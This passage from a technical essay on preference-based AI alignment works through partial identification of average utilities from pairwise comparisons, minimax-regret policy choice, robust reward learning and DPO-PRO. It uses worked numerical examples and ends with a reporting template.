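Suppose evaluators make no errors, and each evaluator's utility for A minus their utility for B lies between −1 and 1. If 60% prefer A, the average difference is lowest when they barely prefer it and everyone else strongly prefers B:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4

A's average utility minus B's is highest when A's supporters care as much as possible and B's supporters barely care, which gives 0.6. Strict preferences can come arbitrarily close to the upper and lower limits without reaching them. The comparisons therefore don't show whether A or B has the higher average utility, and the same is true of any split short of unanimity. Molinari describes a similar result for the average effect of a treatment, where the range always includes zero without added assumptions. The median difference, however, must be positive because a majority gains from A.

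The average is positive if A's supporters gain, on average, more than two-thirds as much as B's supporters lose. If we assume that both sides care equally, the average is therefore positive, which favours A. Pairwise choices can't support that assumption, but stated amounts or other measures of preference strength could.

An assumed link function also narrows the range when evaluators make errors:

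| How evaluators choose | Possible average difference |
|---|---|
| Without errors | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Logistic link, noise scale 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.37 |
| Logistic link, noise scale 1 | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| Linear link, (1 + d)/2 | 0.2 |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that pooled choices always give a single figure for the average only when the link is linear. The last two rows give precise but contradictory answers, so a narrow range is not evidence that the assumption behind it is right.

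### Choosing a policy across the range

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends basing the decision on ranges like these and focuses on the minimax-regret rule. A policy's regret is the gap between its average utility and that of the best available policy. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A maximin rule instead picks the policy with the highest worst-case average utility.

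Suppose A's utility minus B's lies between −0.4 and 0.6, and the model currently gives B, whose utility counts as zero. A new policy gives A with probability q. If the true difference is 0.6, the best policy always gives A, and the new policy's regret is 0.6(1 − q). If the difference is −0.4, the best policy always gives B, and the regret is 0.4q. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.6.

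| Policy | Lowest average utility | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| A 60% of the time | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.60 |

Maximin keeps B, and would do so even if 99% of evaluators preferred A, because the average difference could still be −0.01. If A were the current answer, with a utility of zero, maximin would keep A. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maximin rules also preserve the status quo in a more general setting, whatever the data. Regret doesn't depend on which answer is assigned zero utility, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

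The same paper considers a weaker standard, admissibility, which excludes a rule only if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. In the paper's setting, partial identification makes every rule admissible, so a decision-maker still has to choose between maximin and minimax regret.

With these bounds, the rate at which the minimax-regret policy gives A always equals the rate at which evaluators prefer it. Manski showed that the minimax-regret rule generally mixes two options when either could be better. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) notes that this happens even if the decision-maker knows the identified set exactly, so more labels of the same kind would not remove the need to mix.

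If a developer wants to give every user the same answer, A is the better choice because its worst-case regret is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for B. A shortcut is to check the midpoint of the range, which is 0.1 here. A positive midpoint favours A. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a midpoint rule of this kind for medical and social treatments.

The result also depends on which policies are available. If a divergence budget prevented the model from giving A more than half the time, the minimax-regret policy would give A 30% of the time instead of 60%. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a regret bound for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. A developer who changes the budget must repeat the calculation.

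*Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* (2015) shows that partially identified effects still lead to a partial ranking of policies, in which some pairs can be ordered and others cannot. Which pairs can be ordered depends on the assumptions, the available policies and how much weight the decision-maker gives to different people.

### Robust reward learning

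Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same reasoning to rewards. They point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the feedback and then treat it as the true one. Their alternative starts with a loss L(r, x), the cost of decision x if the true reward is r. If R is the set of all rewards that fit, they choose the x that achieves

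min over x of [ max over r in R of L(r, x) ]

They call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the decision. It can be zero even when many rewards fit the feedback, as long as one decision is best under all of them.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return, m and M, among all rewards that fit the feedback, and reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can't be wrong by more than (M − m)/2. They prove that if some reward satisfies every feedback constraint by a margin, the data and computation the algorithm needs grow only polynomially with the size of the task.

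In their experiment, an agent drives along a three-lane road and passes balls, squares and triangles, which a simulated person values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm used six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, to estimate how much better it is to always steer right than to always steer left. The true difference was 0.39. The feedback was consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

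An arbitrary reward might have come closer than 0.2 by luck, so the benefit is the guarantee. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish that steering right was better. The demonstration was small, with three unknown values, and the algorithm received exact descriptions of the policies and the road. Rob-ReL treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so one mistaken label could exclude the true reward.

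### Wide ranges, caution and computing cost

Even a range as wide as −0.4 to 0.6 can be useful. Reporting 0.2 instead would be more precise, but only because of the linear link. The range also helps the developer decide what to collect next. For example, the 20% to 60% range for A is a reason to collect best-of-three choices, which would replace it with a single figure.

Worst cases can be far-fetched, and a policy designed around them may be too cautious. An average difference of −0.4, for example, requires all of A's supporters to be almost indifferent and all of B's to care as much as possible. The developer can exclude such cases with an explicit assumption, such as that neither side cares more than twice as much as the other on average. The range then narrows to between −0.1 and 0.4, and the minimax-regret policy gives A 80% of the time.

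*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier robust versions of DPO were too cautious because they also guarded against unlikely prompts and responses. Its method, DPO-PRO, guards only against errors in the choice probabilities. It replaces each estimated probability P with the least favourable value within √(ρP(1 − P)) of it, where the developer chooses ρ. At ρ = 0.1, an estimated 73% preference for A over B could be anything from 59% to 87%, and the loss is lowest when the policy fits 59%. With β = 1, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.4 instead of 2.7.

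The method was tested by training Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback with different amounts of added label noise. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained model's answers beat the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Preferences reversed | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 35.2% | 33.5% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

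Caution lowered performance by up to 3.4 percentage points with clean labels and raised it by less than 2 when most labels were wrong. The method looked better on a second task, in which a language model wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' calls to mothers. Without added noise, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.3 earned 6% more reward than DPO, as measured by reward functions written by people. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels for this task were already noisy because they came from another language model. In either case, the comparisons don't determine ρ, so the developer has to justify it separately.

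Exact bounds are hard to compute. The ranking program has six unknowns for three responses but 3.6 million for ten, and a language model can produce far more responses than that. Approximate methods are more practical. DPO-PRO adds almost no computation because its worst case has a simple formula. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model against the least favourable reward model among those that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. This accounts for different rewards within the chosen family, but not for the possibility that the family is wrong. Frauen and colleagues list partial identification and sensitivity analysis for preference data as a direction for future research.

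A developer can also retrain under several plausible settings and compare the resulting policies. A few runs will usually understate the range of possible results, because untried settings could give more extreme ones.

### A reporting template

A report on a preference dataset can start by listing the targets and giving the range for each one under increasingly strong assumptions. Suppose the developer has 10,000 labels on each pair for the sore-knee prompt. The margin of error on each 60% figure is then about one percentage point, which the ranges below ignore.

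| Target | Assumptions | Identified set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluators who rank A first | Everyone has a strict ranking | 20% to 60% |
| Same | Also, at most 10% rank A last | 20% to 30% |
| Average utility of A minus that of B | No errors, and differences between −1 and 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Same | Also, neither side cares more than twice as much as the other | −0.1 to 0.4 |

The second part of the report covers the trained policy. The baseline here uses a logistic link with a noise scale of 1, β = 0.2, equal weights on the three pairs, and a reference model that gives each response with probability 1/3. Each later row changes one setting.

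| Setting | Policy gives A | Policy gives C |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76% | 5% |
| Normal link, rescaled so that a 73% preference still means a gap of 1 | 76% | 5% |
| Normal link, not rescaled | 62% | 11% |
| β = 0.1 | 93% | 0.4% |
| β = 0.4 | 57% | 15% |
| Reference model gives C 80% of the time, and A and B 10% each | 56% | 30% |
| A–C pair has ten times the weight of each other pair | 68% | 8% |
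| A–C pair has a tenth of the weight of each other pair | 85% | 2% |

The pair weights matter because no set of Bradley–Terry rewards exactly fits three 60% preferences. The shape of the link function makes almost no difference once the developer has fixed the scale.

A is the most common answer in every row, so the developer can report that result with some confidence. The share of users the model tells to see a doctor varies from 0.4% to 30%, and the developer shouldn't present any one of these figures as what evaluators wanted. If the decision depends on how many people rank A first, the developer could measure that share to within five percentage points by having roughly 400 new evaluators choose the best of the three responses.
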